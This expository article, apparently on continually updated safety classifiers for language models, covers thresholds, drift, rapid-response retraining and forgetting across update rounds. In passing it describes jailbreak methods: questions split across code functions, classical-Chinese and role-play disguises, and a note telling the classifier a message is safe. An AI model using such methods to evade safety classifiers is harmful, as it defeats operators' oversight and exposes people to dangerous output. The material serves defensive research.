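# Regression, forgetting and poisoning in continually updated safety classifiers

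## What safety classifiers do and why they are retrained

A safety classifier is a model that labels the traffic of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Depending on the label, the operator blocks an item, sends it for a closer check or lets it through. The classifier runs alongside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and is usually far smaller. Developers also train the language model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. The classifier is a second barrier against them. Safety classifiers are also commonly called guardrails, and *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the classifier passes the exchange and the language model produces harmful content.

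Operators usually have to retrain a safety classifier repeatedly because attackers keep finding ways around it. The operator collects the attacks that got through, uses them to retrain the classifier, and releases the new version. Each such cycle is called an update round.

### What the classifier reads and returns

A classifier that reads only the request can stop an attack before the language model does any computation on it, while one that reads only the answer can catch harmful content however the user obtained it. Attackers have found ways around both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on an earlier system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That system paired a request classifier with an answer classifier. Some attackers hid a harmful question inside a codebase, split across functions that each returned an innocent fragment,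 and told the model to assemble the question and answer it. Others had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, such as food flavourings, so that the answer made sense only when read with the request.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then evaluates the growing answer together with the request, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is roughly half the rate, but with only two vulnerabilities found, the difference could be due to chance. Detecting attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation requires even more context, and some of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues survey evaluate the whole session.

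A safety classifier returns at least a score that rises with the estimated chance that the item is harmful. Some classifiers return more. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the security company Sangfor that gives a harmful-or-harmless label, a broad category of harm and a written justification.

A flagged exchange is not always refused. In Anthropic's later design, a classifier that needs very little compute, because it reuses the language model's own internal activations, scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system blocks an exchange only on the basis of the two classifiers' combined score. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because its flag only triggers the second check. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers blocked requests.

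### From a score to a block

The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write down the usual way to set it. Take a set C of harmless prompts and compute the score s(x) of each. Pick a budget α, the share of harmless prompts that the operator is willing to block by mistake. Then

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C },

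and the classifier blocks every item with s(x) > τ. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores. No attack enters this calculation. How many attacks the classifier catches depends on how many happen to score above a line that harmless traffic has fixed.

The budget therefore holds only for harmless traffic that resembles C. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had typed. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget, depending on the language model it was guarding. Small changes to the threshold can also greatly change how much of an attack class (a family of attacks that share a technique or a kind of harm) a detector catches. When the same detector guarded the model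 Llama-2, with its threshold reset on real-user prompts, it caught 11.4% of one class while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of that class while flagging 7.6%.

Operators sometimes deliberately set a classifier to block requests that are probably benign as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". With the margin in place, a jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the classifier's boundary still obtains only content of little danger.

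### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented, and they favor the classifier because harmful requests are rarer in most real services.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, the remaining 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 179, or about 45%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.57.

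So a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred is wrong in more than half of its flags. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the same classifier would make one false flag, and its precision would rise to almost 99% and its F1 to 0.88. Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful items are in the data, and they are usually far more common in test sets than in live traffic. The false positive rate and recall don't depend on how common harmful items are, provided that the items within each row are typical of the traffic.

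A false positive rate of even 1% is far too high for a large service. On one million harmless requests a day, it means 10,000 wrong blocks. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its viability. At that rate, the same million requests would produce 3,800 wrong blocks. Their newer system flagged 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it ran on live traffic but its verdicts had no effect. That rate would produce 500 wrong blocks. (Both figures are shares of all queries, including any that deserved a block, so the actual false positive rates should be slightly lower.) If 100 harmful requests also arrived that day and the newer system caught every one, wrong blocks would still outnumber right ones by five to one.

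Over-blocking can lower a model's measured performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5's safeguards interfered with outside tests, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic had knowingly accepted such losses. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

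### Drift

All of these rates describe a classifier on one body of traffic, but the attacks and ordinary requests that reach it change over time. This change is called drift. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trace it to user behavior. People ask for different things as they grow used to chatbots, and attackers look for new loopholes when developers close old ones. Jailbreaks that work then spread through websites and forums, so a trick that was rare one month can be common a few months later.

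A frozen classifier keeps the boundary it learned from older examples, so it tends to miss attacks that look unlike them. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on the first month of data from 2023 missed a growing share of jailbreaks in later months. Guard models that their makers never update show the same weakness on attack classes absent from their training data. Harmless prompts change too, so a threshold the operator chose for last year's prompts becomes less reliable, as in the Dolly experiment.

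Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm which slips past a classifier is counted as passed traffic and leaves the number of blocks unchanged, so an operator who watches only the block rate will not notice the decay. The same attack can also affect classifiers differently. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attack strings aimed at a classifier built on the small language model DeBERTa lowered its scores to about 0.01, which made the attacks look like safe traffic. On Llama Guard, another safety classifier, the same strings raised the average score to 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary items. The set held only 22 examples, too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that two operators facing the same attack may need different updates.

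Makers of spam filters and antivirus products faced these problems earlier. Spammers learned to misspell the words that triggered filters, and virus writers altered their code until scanners no longer detected it. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software and borrow continuous retraining from work on Android malware and network intrusion.

### Three reasons to update

The most familiar reason for retraining is that users find new ways to make the same kinds of harmful request. Ming and colleagues give examples from Sangfor's traffic, where users rewrote harmful requests in classical Chinese, framed them as role play or disguised them in mathematical symbols. The classifier already covered the intent behind these requests, but the text no longer resembled anything in its training data.

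Fable 5 needed such an update within weeks of its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Earlier that month, a company spokesperson had told Fortune (2026), when discussing a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers against new threats.

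Sometimes a classifier misses a harmful request with ordinary wording because its training data didn't cover that kind of harm. For example, a bank that used Sangfor's product noticed that the classifier had let through requests for help with gambling, a subject missing from its training examples. The requests were phrased normally, so a detector that looks for odd-looking text would have missed them too. Ming and colleagues report that such gaps are discovered mainly through customers.

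The third reason is that the operator changes its policy on what to block, which can happen even when traffic stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu note that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice the deployed classifier defines it, and that definition dates from when the classifier was trained. They tested what happens when an operator adds a clause to its policy. The clause counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On one data set, two classifiers that had not been trained on such a clause caught a share of these violations about 12 percentage points lower than their share of the violations they had been trained on. A third classifier, which had been trained on the clause, caught 91% of these violations.

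Policies can also loosen. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what Fable 5's biology classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, then updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

Unlike the other two, a policy change can make old labels wrong. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. This is reasonable when only the attacks are new, because a prompt that was a jailbreak last year is still one now, but it fails when the policy changes. A question about lab results that was correctly labeled "block" in June may need the label "allow" in August. If the operator keeps the old label in the training set, the classifier will continue to be trained on the old policy.

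### Why operators retrain the classifier first

An operator could respond to each new jailbreak by retraining the language model, but Piet and colleagues observe that this is so slow and expensive for the largest models that their safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks. A separate classifier is cheap enough to update much more often. Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and runs beside much larger models. When people did most of the work of updating it, each new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four a month, which Ming and colleagues considered too slow. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the export controls and the announcement of the new classifier.

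Each retraining can also make the classifier worse. Training on new attacks can lower average performance on older ones, which is called forgetting. The new version may also misjudge particular items that the old one got right, even if average performance holds steady or improves. These errors are called negative flips. To save on human labelling, operators may let the current classifier label the training data for its successor, which can then learn to repeat the current one's mistakes. Outsiders whose text ends up in the training data can plant examples there to change what the classifier learns, which is called poisoning. Even a sound new version can fail on release, for instance because the operator kept the old threshold although the new scores run higher, or had no quick way to restore the previous version.

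## How a few caught attacks become a new version

An update round often starts from a handful of attacks that got past the classifier, too few to train on by themselves. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write many variants of each caught attack, a step known as proliferation, and training the classifier on those variants. Anthropic has since adopted this method. Peng and colleagues noted that outsiders had publicly broken strong new defenses within hours of their release, and proposed that operators prepare to repair their defenses quickly instead of looking for an unbreakable one.

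In a full round, the operator detects an attack, confirms it, generates variants, adds harmless examples, trains the classifier, sets its threshold and releases it.

### Detecting attacks after the fact

The live classifier has missed the attack, so the operator has to find it some other way. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, though not while the language model is still writing it. No user is waiting for a later check, so the operator can use a larger model or a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop people from using it to develop biological weapons. Anthropic runs such later checks on stored traffic and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It also runs a bug bounty,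 which according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain.

The drawback is that the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues consider this tolerable when each failure does little damage, but not when a single answer could cause substantial harm. Anthropic assumes that someone developing a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would have limited use. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. Anthropic is less sure of its protection if a short exchange is enough to help an attacker.

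Some systems search for new attacks automatically by measuring how unusual each request is. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, turn each prompt x into a vector f(x) and compute its distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

μ_c is the average vector of class c (safe or unsafe), and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the training prompts vary. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training prompts vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a cut-off, the system treats the prompt as new and starts an update. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method caught 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct.

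The method can miss new harms in ordinary wording. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on threats that Sangfor had seen in production, it never flagged false claims about which country a territory belongs to, or dangerous safety advice. Sangfor's own system therefore compares meanings. It scores each conversation by its distance from the ten nearest training examples and keeps those that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. Once at least 30 such conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

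### Confirming and ranking what was caught

An unusual prompt may not be a jailbreak, and a jailbreak attempt may fail, so Piet and colleagues use a monitor that tests whether suspected jailbreaks work. It separates the suspected jailbreak wording from the question it carries, attaches the wording to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the language model answers them. If the model does, the wording counts as a jailbreak. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while a continually retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the monitor found some machine-generated attacks that the classifier missed because its training data contained nothing like them. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for a classifier to be retrained automatically on what it flags.

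At Sangfor, staff confirm every threat before a round begins. They write down how it works and what does and doesn't count as an example of it, then add at least 30 examples. For instance, a text about gambling counts as harmful if it helps someone gamble, but not if it merely mentions odds or casinos. Modern prose with a few archaic words doesn't count as a classical Chinese jailbreak. This preparation takes about two hours, and all the later steps depend on it.

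Operators also have to decide which attacks to fix first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest level, because every scanner detects that flaw.

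The bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers reported would probably have ranked low on this scale, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier while Fable 5 was under export controls, so severity alone doesn't determine which attacks lead to an update round.

### Writing the variants

To proliferate an attack, Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B one caught jailbreak and a different harmful request. They told it to summarize the jailbreak's strategy and then write a new prompt that applied the strategy to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack class. The variants use the same technique on different subjects, so the classifier may learn the technique instead of memorizing one prompt.

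The number of variants made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier on the caught attacks alone, 12% of new attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 variants per class, about 1.3% did. They repeated the caught attacks until both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training. Using a better model to write the variants mattered less. The strongest model they tried led to about 40% fewer successful attacks than the weakest, but the number did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

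Many variants fail. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the model was supposed to write a coded request for help hacking into a network, but the text decodes to a muddled question about ensuring "secure access". In another, a request for bomb instructions became a request for a homemade device that warns the neighborhood of an emergency. Peng and colleagues don't describe any step for removing such failures. If they stay in the training set with the label "harmful", they teach the classifier to block harmless requests.

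Ming and colleagues control this step more tightly. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model first derives a set of rewriting rules from the examples. For classical Chinese, one rule changes the text to an archaic register and another replaces explicit terms with allusions. The system then applies combinations of these rules to plainly worded requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones that staff have already labeled. In symbols,

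x = (o_k ∘ … ∘ o_1)(s),

where s is the plain request, the o's are the rules and x is the new training example. The example keeps the label of s, since the rules are meant to change only its form. If the result could pass for a discussion of history or literature, the system discards it.

A new category of harm has no special form to copy, so the language models imitate the examples and vary the topic, for instance from poker to baccarat. Sangfor uses three language models, partly because any single one refuses too many requests. A round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful. Half are in Chinese and half in English, except for classical Chinese.

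The system then checks each example's format and label. Sangfor gives its judge model the boundary that staff wrote down at the start, because a judge model asked a general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to flag both a betting guide and a warning about gambling, or clear both, since they use much the same words. The system also checks the batch as a whole. For instance, examples of a new jailbreak technique must span all ten of the company's harm categories, so that the classifier doesn't learn to recognize the technique only in requests about drugs. Whatever fails goes back to be rewritten. Finally, the system uses the deployed classifier to pick the most useful examples and keeps 50% to 70% of the batch.

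### Why the harmless examples must resemble the attacks

A classifier can learn any feature that separates the two labels in its training data, including one that has nothing to do with harm. If every harmful example in a batch is in classical Chinese and every harmless one is in modern Chinese, the classifier could label the whole batch correctly just by detecting classical Chinese. After release, it would block students who ask about old poems. To prevent this, the harmless examples have to share whatever is new about the attack, whether that is its form or its topic.

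Sangfor does both. For a jailbreak technique, it applies the same rewriting rules to harmless requests. Most of these are ordinary, but 20% to 30% must be near misses that come close to the boundary. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is a near miss on the same topic, because otherwise the classifier could learn to block the whole topic. The following pairs are condensed from Ming and colleagues' examples.

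| Threat | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous safety advice | During a gas leak, turn on the exhaust fan (which can ignite the gas) | During a gas leak, open the windows, leave and call for help |
| Gambling | Which betting system is more scientific for a dice game? | How can banks detect illegal flows of money? |
| Role play | Play a drug that tempts new users to try it | Play a Roman fire chief who directs an evacuation |
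| Mathematical disguise | Equations whose solution is a script for a romance scam | Equations whose solution is good practice against money laundering |

Sangfor's classifier had a severe case of this problem before its role-play update. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, so it was mostly reacting to the role play itself. The false positive rate in live traffic was probably lower, because the test sets include harmless prompts it was already known to have flagged. After the update, it flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts and still caught 97.7% of the harmful ones. On gambling, the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, while the share of harmful requests caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%.

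These figures show that an update can improve both error rates at once, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the matched harmless examples. Measuring that would require training another version with unrelated harmless examples, and Ming and colleagues report no such test.

When Anthropic trained a classifier on proliferated attacks, its false positive rate on biology questions from GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had probably begun to block more general biology, and proposes adding advanced but harmless biology questions to the training data. The benchmark in *Rapid Response* could easily miss this problem. Peng and colleagues took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier that blocked every coded message or every long role play would score only slightly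 worse on this test if few WildChat users wrote that way.

### Training the classifier and resetting the threshold

Peng and colleagues compared five ways to use the variants:

- fine-tuning the classifier, that is, training it further on the variants and harmless prompts
- having a language model write text patterns (regular expressions) that match the attacks
- training a simple statistical model on numerical representations of the prompts
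- showing the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt
- adding a sentence to the user's prompt that steers the language model away from the attack

Peng and colleagues tested these defenses against six attack classes. In some, the attacker hides the request in a cipher or a programming task, or tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing. In others, the attacker leads the conversation gradually toward a forbidden subject, uses another model to reword the request until it works, or fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. This last attack failed at first because the classifier, Llama Guard 2, detected the harmful content. They then added a note to each message stating that it was safe, and the classifier, which is itself a language model, followed the note and labeled the messages safe.

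Each class also had a variant that the defenses never saw in training. For ciphers, the training examples used the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. After one caught example per class, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% on the strategies it had seen and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over three language models. Text patterns also did very well on the seen strategies, reducing the success rate more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants, as expected of a method that matches wording.

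Fine-tuning was a single pass over 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. All the attack classes were in this one training set, so the benchmark can't show whether learning a new class makes the classifier forget an earlier one. It also doesn't test whether the classifier still catches the plain harmful requests it could recognize before the update. An operator who catches one new technique in March and another in April has to train in sequence, and *Rapid Response* doesn't measure how the April update would affect detection of the March technique.

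Later systems do train in sequence. Yang and colleagues exposed a very small classifier, with 137 million parameters, to successive waves of attacks and adjusted only a small part of it each time. It typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, while Llama Guard needed four. Such light updates may limit performance. In Sangfor's comparison, the method was sometimes faster but ended with a lower F1 on all six threats, even when Ming and colleagues gave it Sangfor's full batch of examples. In each round, Sangfor trains a fresh copy of its base model on the new examples and those kept from earlier rounds.

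Training changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer block the same share of traffic. Peng and colleagues choose the new one to keep the share of refused harmless prompts constant. For a set C of harmless prompts, they look for the threshold τ_new at which

share of C with s_new(x) > τ_new = share of C with s_old(x) > τ_old,

where s_old and s_new are the scores before and after training. Without this step a new version could appear to stop more attacks simply because it blocked more of everything. But they set the threshold on the training data, and a classifier usually gives harmless prompts lower scores there than on new traffic. A threshold chosen this way tends to be too low, and the refusal rate on test prompts did go up slightly. They also suspect that part of the good result came from the classifier adapting to WildChat in particular. Harmless prompts that played no part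 in training would make for a safer threshold.

### How fast and how well it works in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists proliferation as one of its methods for rapid response. Anthropic ranks new jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks. It tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system, training on variants of the older half and testing on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

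This is a more realistic test than the one in *Rapid Response*, where the researchers designed the unseen variants themselves. It probably still overstates the method's performance a little, because an attacker who tries one idea for several days can leave near-copies of it in both halves. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defense for AI agents, avoids this by keeping all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. (Its updates mostly revise a written list of permitted and forbidden intents, without retraining the classifier.) Also, the attackers in the later half of Anthropic's data had never faced the updated classifier, so the test doesn't show how well it works once they adapt to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks around it.

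Retraining takes up only a small part of the time. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days. At Sangfor, a round takes 16 hours: two of staff time at the start, about five for language models to write the examples, three for checks and six for training. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail took 24 hours because they needed a further stage of corrective training. When staff did the work by hand, a round took 40 to 90 hours. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the wait for release review, which, together with the arrival of new threats, now determines the pace of updates.

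Ordinary drift is slow enough to allow for this delay. Piet and colleagues' frozen detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so waiting a day or even a week would have made little difference. A severe jailbreak that is already in use needs a faster response. For the worst cases, Anthropic plans to start deploying provisional measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

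Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update to Sangfor's classifier. For 14 of them, the pipeline produced a version that met the company's own release rule without staff having to take over. Some outside evidence suggests that the updates taught the classifier more than the peculiarities of Sangfor's traffic. Ming and colleagues tested it on attacks that they reproduced from published research and kept out of training. The classical Chinese update raised F1 on such attacks from 75 to 94, and the update against mathematical disguises raised it from 77 to 92.

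The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate Sangfor's examples write poorly in such languages, so the system failed twice and then handed the case to staff. Other attacks may need more than new examples. Anthropic allows weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness, because it may have to change the system's design, as it did when it introduced the exchange classifier.

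## Forgetting of earlier attack classes and how to prevent it

Forgetting an old attack class is dangerous because old jailbreaks stay online, where attackers can find them and try them again after each release. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in an image classifier in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained the classifier to label pictures correctly even when an attacker had altered them, then fine-tuned it on a series of new kinds of alteration, using only the newest kind each time. Right after fine-tuning on warped images, the classifier labeled 54.5% of them correctly. That fell to 11.2% after the next update and 3.9% after the update after that.

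### Why training on a new class damages an old one

A classifier has no separate compartment for each attack class. All classes share the same parameters, also called weights. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the error changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Let g_new be the gradient on the new class, g_old the gradient on an old one and η the size of the step. The step then changes the loss on the old class by about

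ΔL_old ≈ −η ⟨g_new, g_old⟩.

The brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is calculated by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. A training step that lowers the loss on the new class also lowers it on the old class if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses a negative inner product to detect forgetting during training.

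A made-up classifier with two weights shows how this works. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The feature x₁ measures how odd the text looks, with negative values for very plain text, and x₂ measures how close the subject is to a forbidden topic. The old attack class hides requests in a cipher and has the features (2, 1). The new class, plainly worded requests for help with gambling, has the features (−1, 1). The weights start at (1, 0), so the score depends only on how odd the text looks. For a harmful example, the gradient of the usual loss, −ln p, is (p − 1)x.

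| | Score | Probability of harm | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher (old) | 2 | 0.88 | (−0.24, −0.12) |
| Gambling (new) | −1 | 0.27 | (0.73, −0.73) |

The inner product is (−0.24)(0.73) + (−0.12)(−0.73), or about −0.09, so the two classes conflict. One step of size 1 on the gambling example moves the weights to (0.27, 0.73), which raises the probability for gambling to 0.61 and lowers the probability for the cipher to 0.78. If training continues until gambling reaches 0.95, the weights become (−1, 2), the probability for the cipher falls to 0.50, and the classifier counts odd-looking text as evidence that an input is harmless.

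This classifier could have learned both classes. The weights (1, 4) would give 0.95 for gambling and over 0.99 for the cipher. Training didn't reach these weights because the update contained no ciphers, so a drop in the cipher score didn't increase the loss.

Harmless examples can also cause forgetting. Their gradient is p·x, so training on them lowers the score of everything that shares their features. If an operator adds harmless role plays to an update so that the classifier stops blocking all role play, the classifier also loses some of the evidence it used to recognize harmful role plays.

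How much a classifier forgets depends on how similar the old and new tasks are. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tested this in a small network by changing the second task step by step, from a copy of the first to one that required opposite answers to the same inputs. Forgetting grew as the two tasks' gradients went from aligned to exactly opposed. A policy change that moves a question from "block" to "allow" also requires the opposite answer to the same input, but in that case the operator wants the classifier to forget. Training against one attack can even restore resistance to a similar one. Dai and colleagues' classifier lost much of its resistance to one kind of faint noise when it was trained against warping, then regained all of it when it was trained against another kind of noise.

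The inner-product formula is exact only for very small steps of plain gradient descent, but most training software uses an optimizer that blends each gradient with earlier ones and rescales the step for every weight. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares the old gradients with the optimizer's actual movement and adds up the effect along the whole path. An operator who checks only the raw gradients could miss a harmful step.

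### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, the operator keeps a test set for every attack class and runs all of them after every update. Let a(t, j) be the accuracy on class j after update t. The forgetting of class j after the latest update T is its best earlier accuracy minus its current accuracy:

f_j = max over t < T of a(t, j) − a(T, j).

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, average this over all classes except the newest. The table illustrates this with Dai and colleagues' results. Each row gives the accuracy, in percent, after training on one more kind of alteration.

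| Last trained on | Noise (limited in total) | Warping | Noise (limited per pixel) | Recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (limited in total) | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Noise (limited per pixel) | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Recoloring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

After the last update, forgetting was about 4 points for the first kind of noise, 51 for warping and 12 for the second kind of noise, an average of 22. Over the same period, average accuracy across all four columns rose from 36% to 42%. An operator who watched only average accuracy would have seen an improvement while the defense against warping almost disappeared.

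Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which is the current accuracy on a class minus the accuracy right after the class was learned. If accuracy rose after that point and then fell back, backward transfer misses the loss. Comparing each version only with the one before it is worse, because slow decay goes unnoticed. If five updates each lower accuracy by 3 points, the total loss is 15 points, but no single comparison shows a drop of more than 3.

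Forgetting in a safety classifier is naturally measured by recall on each attack class at a fixed false positive rate, because a lower threshold could otherwise hide the loss. The test sets also need variety. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) examined prompt classifiers with 400 million parameters and found that accuracy on familiar data did not reveal their weaknesses. The classifiers did worse on jailbreaks, flagged many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy when prompts were in capital letters.

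### Retraining from the base model on everything

The most direct remedy is to avoid training in sequence. In every round the operator goes back to the base model and trains it on all the data collected so far:

new version = Train(base model, D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ D_n),

where D₀ is the original training set and the other sets come from the update rounds. The old examples then push back throughout training. Sangfor works this way. Ming and colleagues give a second reason for it, which is that the team can discard a bad round without any trace of it in later versions.

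Every version from v0 to v6 was tested on all six threats. The table shows F1 for the five threats the classifier had learned before the last update.

| Threat | Learned in | F1 when learned | Best F1 before v6 | F1 in v6 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | v1 | 96.65 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 0.41 |
| False territorial claims | v2 | 98.98 | 99.36 | 99.12 | 0.24 |
| Dangerous safety advice | v3 | 99.21 | 99.61 | 99.22 | 0.39 |
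| Gambling | v4 | 98.61 | 99.03 | 98.20 | 0.83 |
| Role play | v5 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 0.57 |

Average forgetting is about half a point, and some of that is noise. The test set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 items, and a fall of 0.39 there amounts to a single extra error.

Results on attacks from outside Sangfor varied more between versions. Ming and colleagues tested each version on 500 classical Chinese attacks that they had reproduced from published research. This set contains no harmless prompts, so recall can be calculated from F1. Recall was about 89% in v1, 95% in v3 and 89% in v6. Backward transfer is therefore zero, but v6 catches about 30 fewer of these attacks than v3 did. General screening also varied. On an OpenAI moderation test set, F1 fell from 77.75 to 73.76 when gambling was added to the classifier's training, then recovered to 76.95 in the next version.

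So scores on old classes can fall even when all their data are in the training set. The role-play round shows this best, because Ming and colleagues report its scores before and after a corrective stage. After ordinary training, the classifier scored 1.5 to 2 points lower than its previous version on each of the four earlier threats. The corrective stage used reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data. The classifier judged each prompt eight times, and the training penalized missed attacks more than false alarms and gave the most weight to prompts the classifier often got wrong. F1 then rose on every threat learned so far, with role play rising from 93.46 to 98.44.

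The same stage lowered F1 on mathematical disguises, which the classifier hadn't learned yet, from 73.19 to 68.67. This isn't forgetting by the usual measure, since the previous version had scored only 66.61. But the stage erased most of the accidental gain from the role-play data, and a test on learned threats alone would not have revealed the loss. This may not be a general pattern, because in the first round the corrective stage raised F1 on dangerous safety advice, also unlearned at that point, from 69.35 to 71.29.

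Full retraining takes more computing time as the data grows. Even Sangfor's small classifier needs six hours of training on eight H100 processors each round. Its original training set had about 200,000 records, and each round adds 2,000 to 2,800. At the pace of spring 2026, with 15 threats in about two months, the training set would double in roughly a year.

To slow this growth, the system runs the deployed classifier eight times on each new example. It keeps every example for which the results are wrong or uncertain, and adds a smaller number of easy ones. In the two rounds where Ming and colleagues tried leaving out the easy examples, F1 on the new threat was 8 to 9 points lower.

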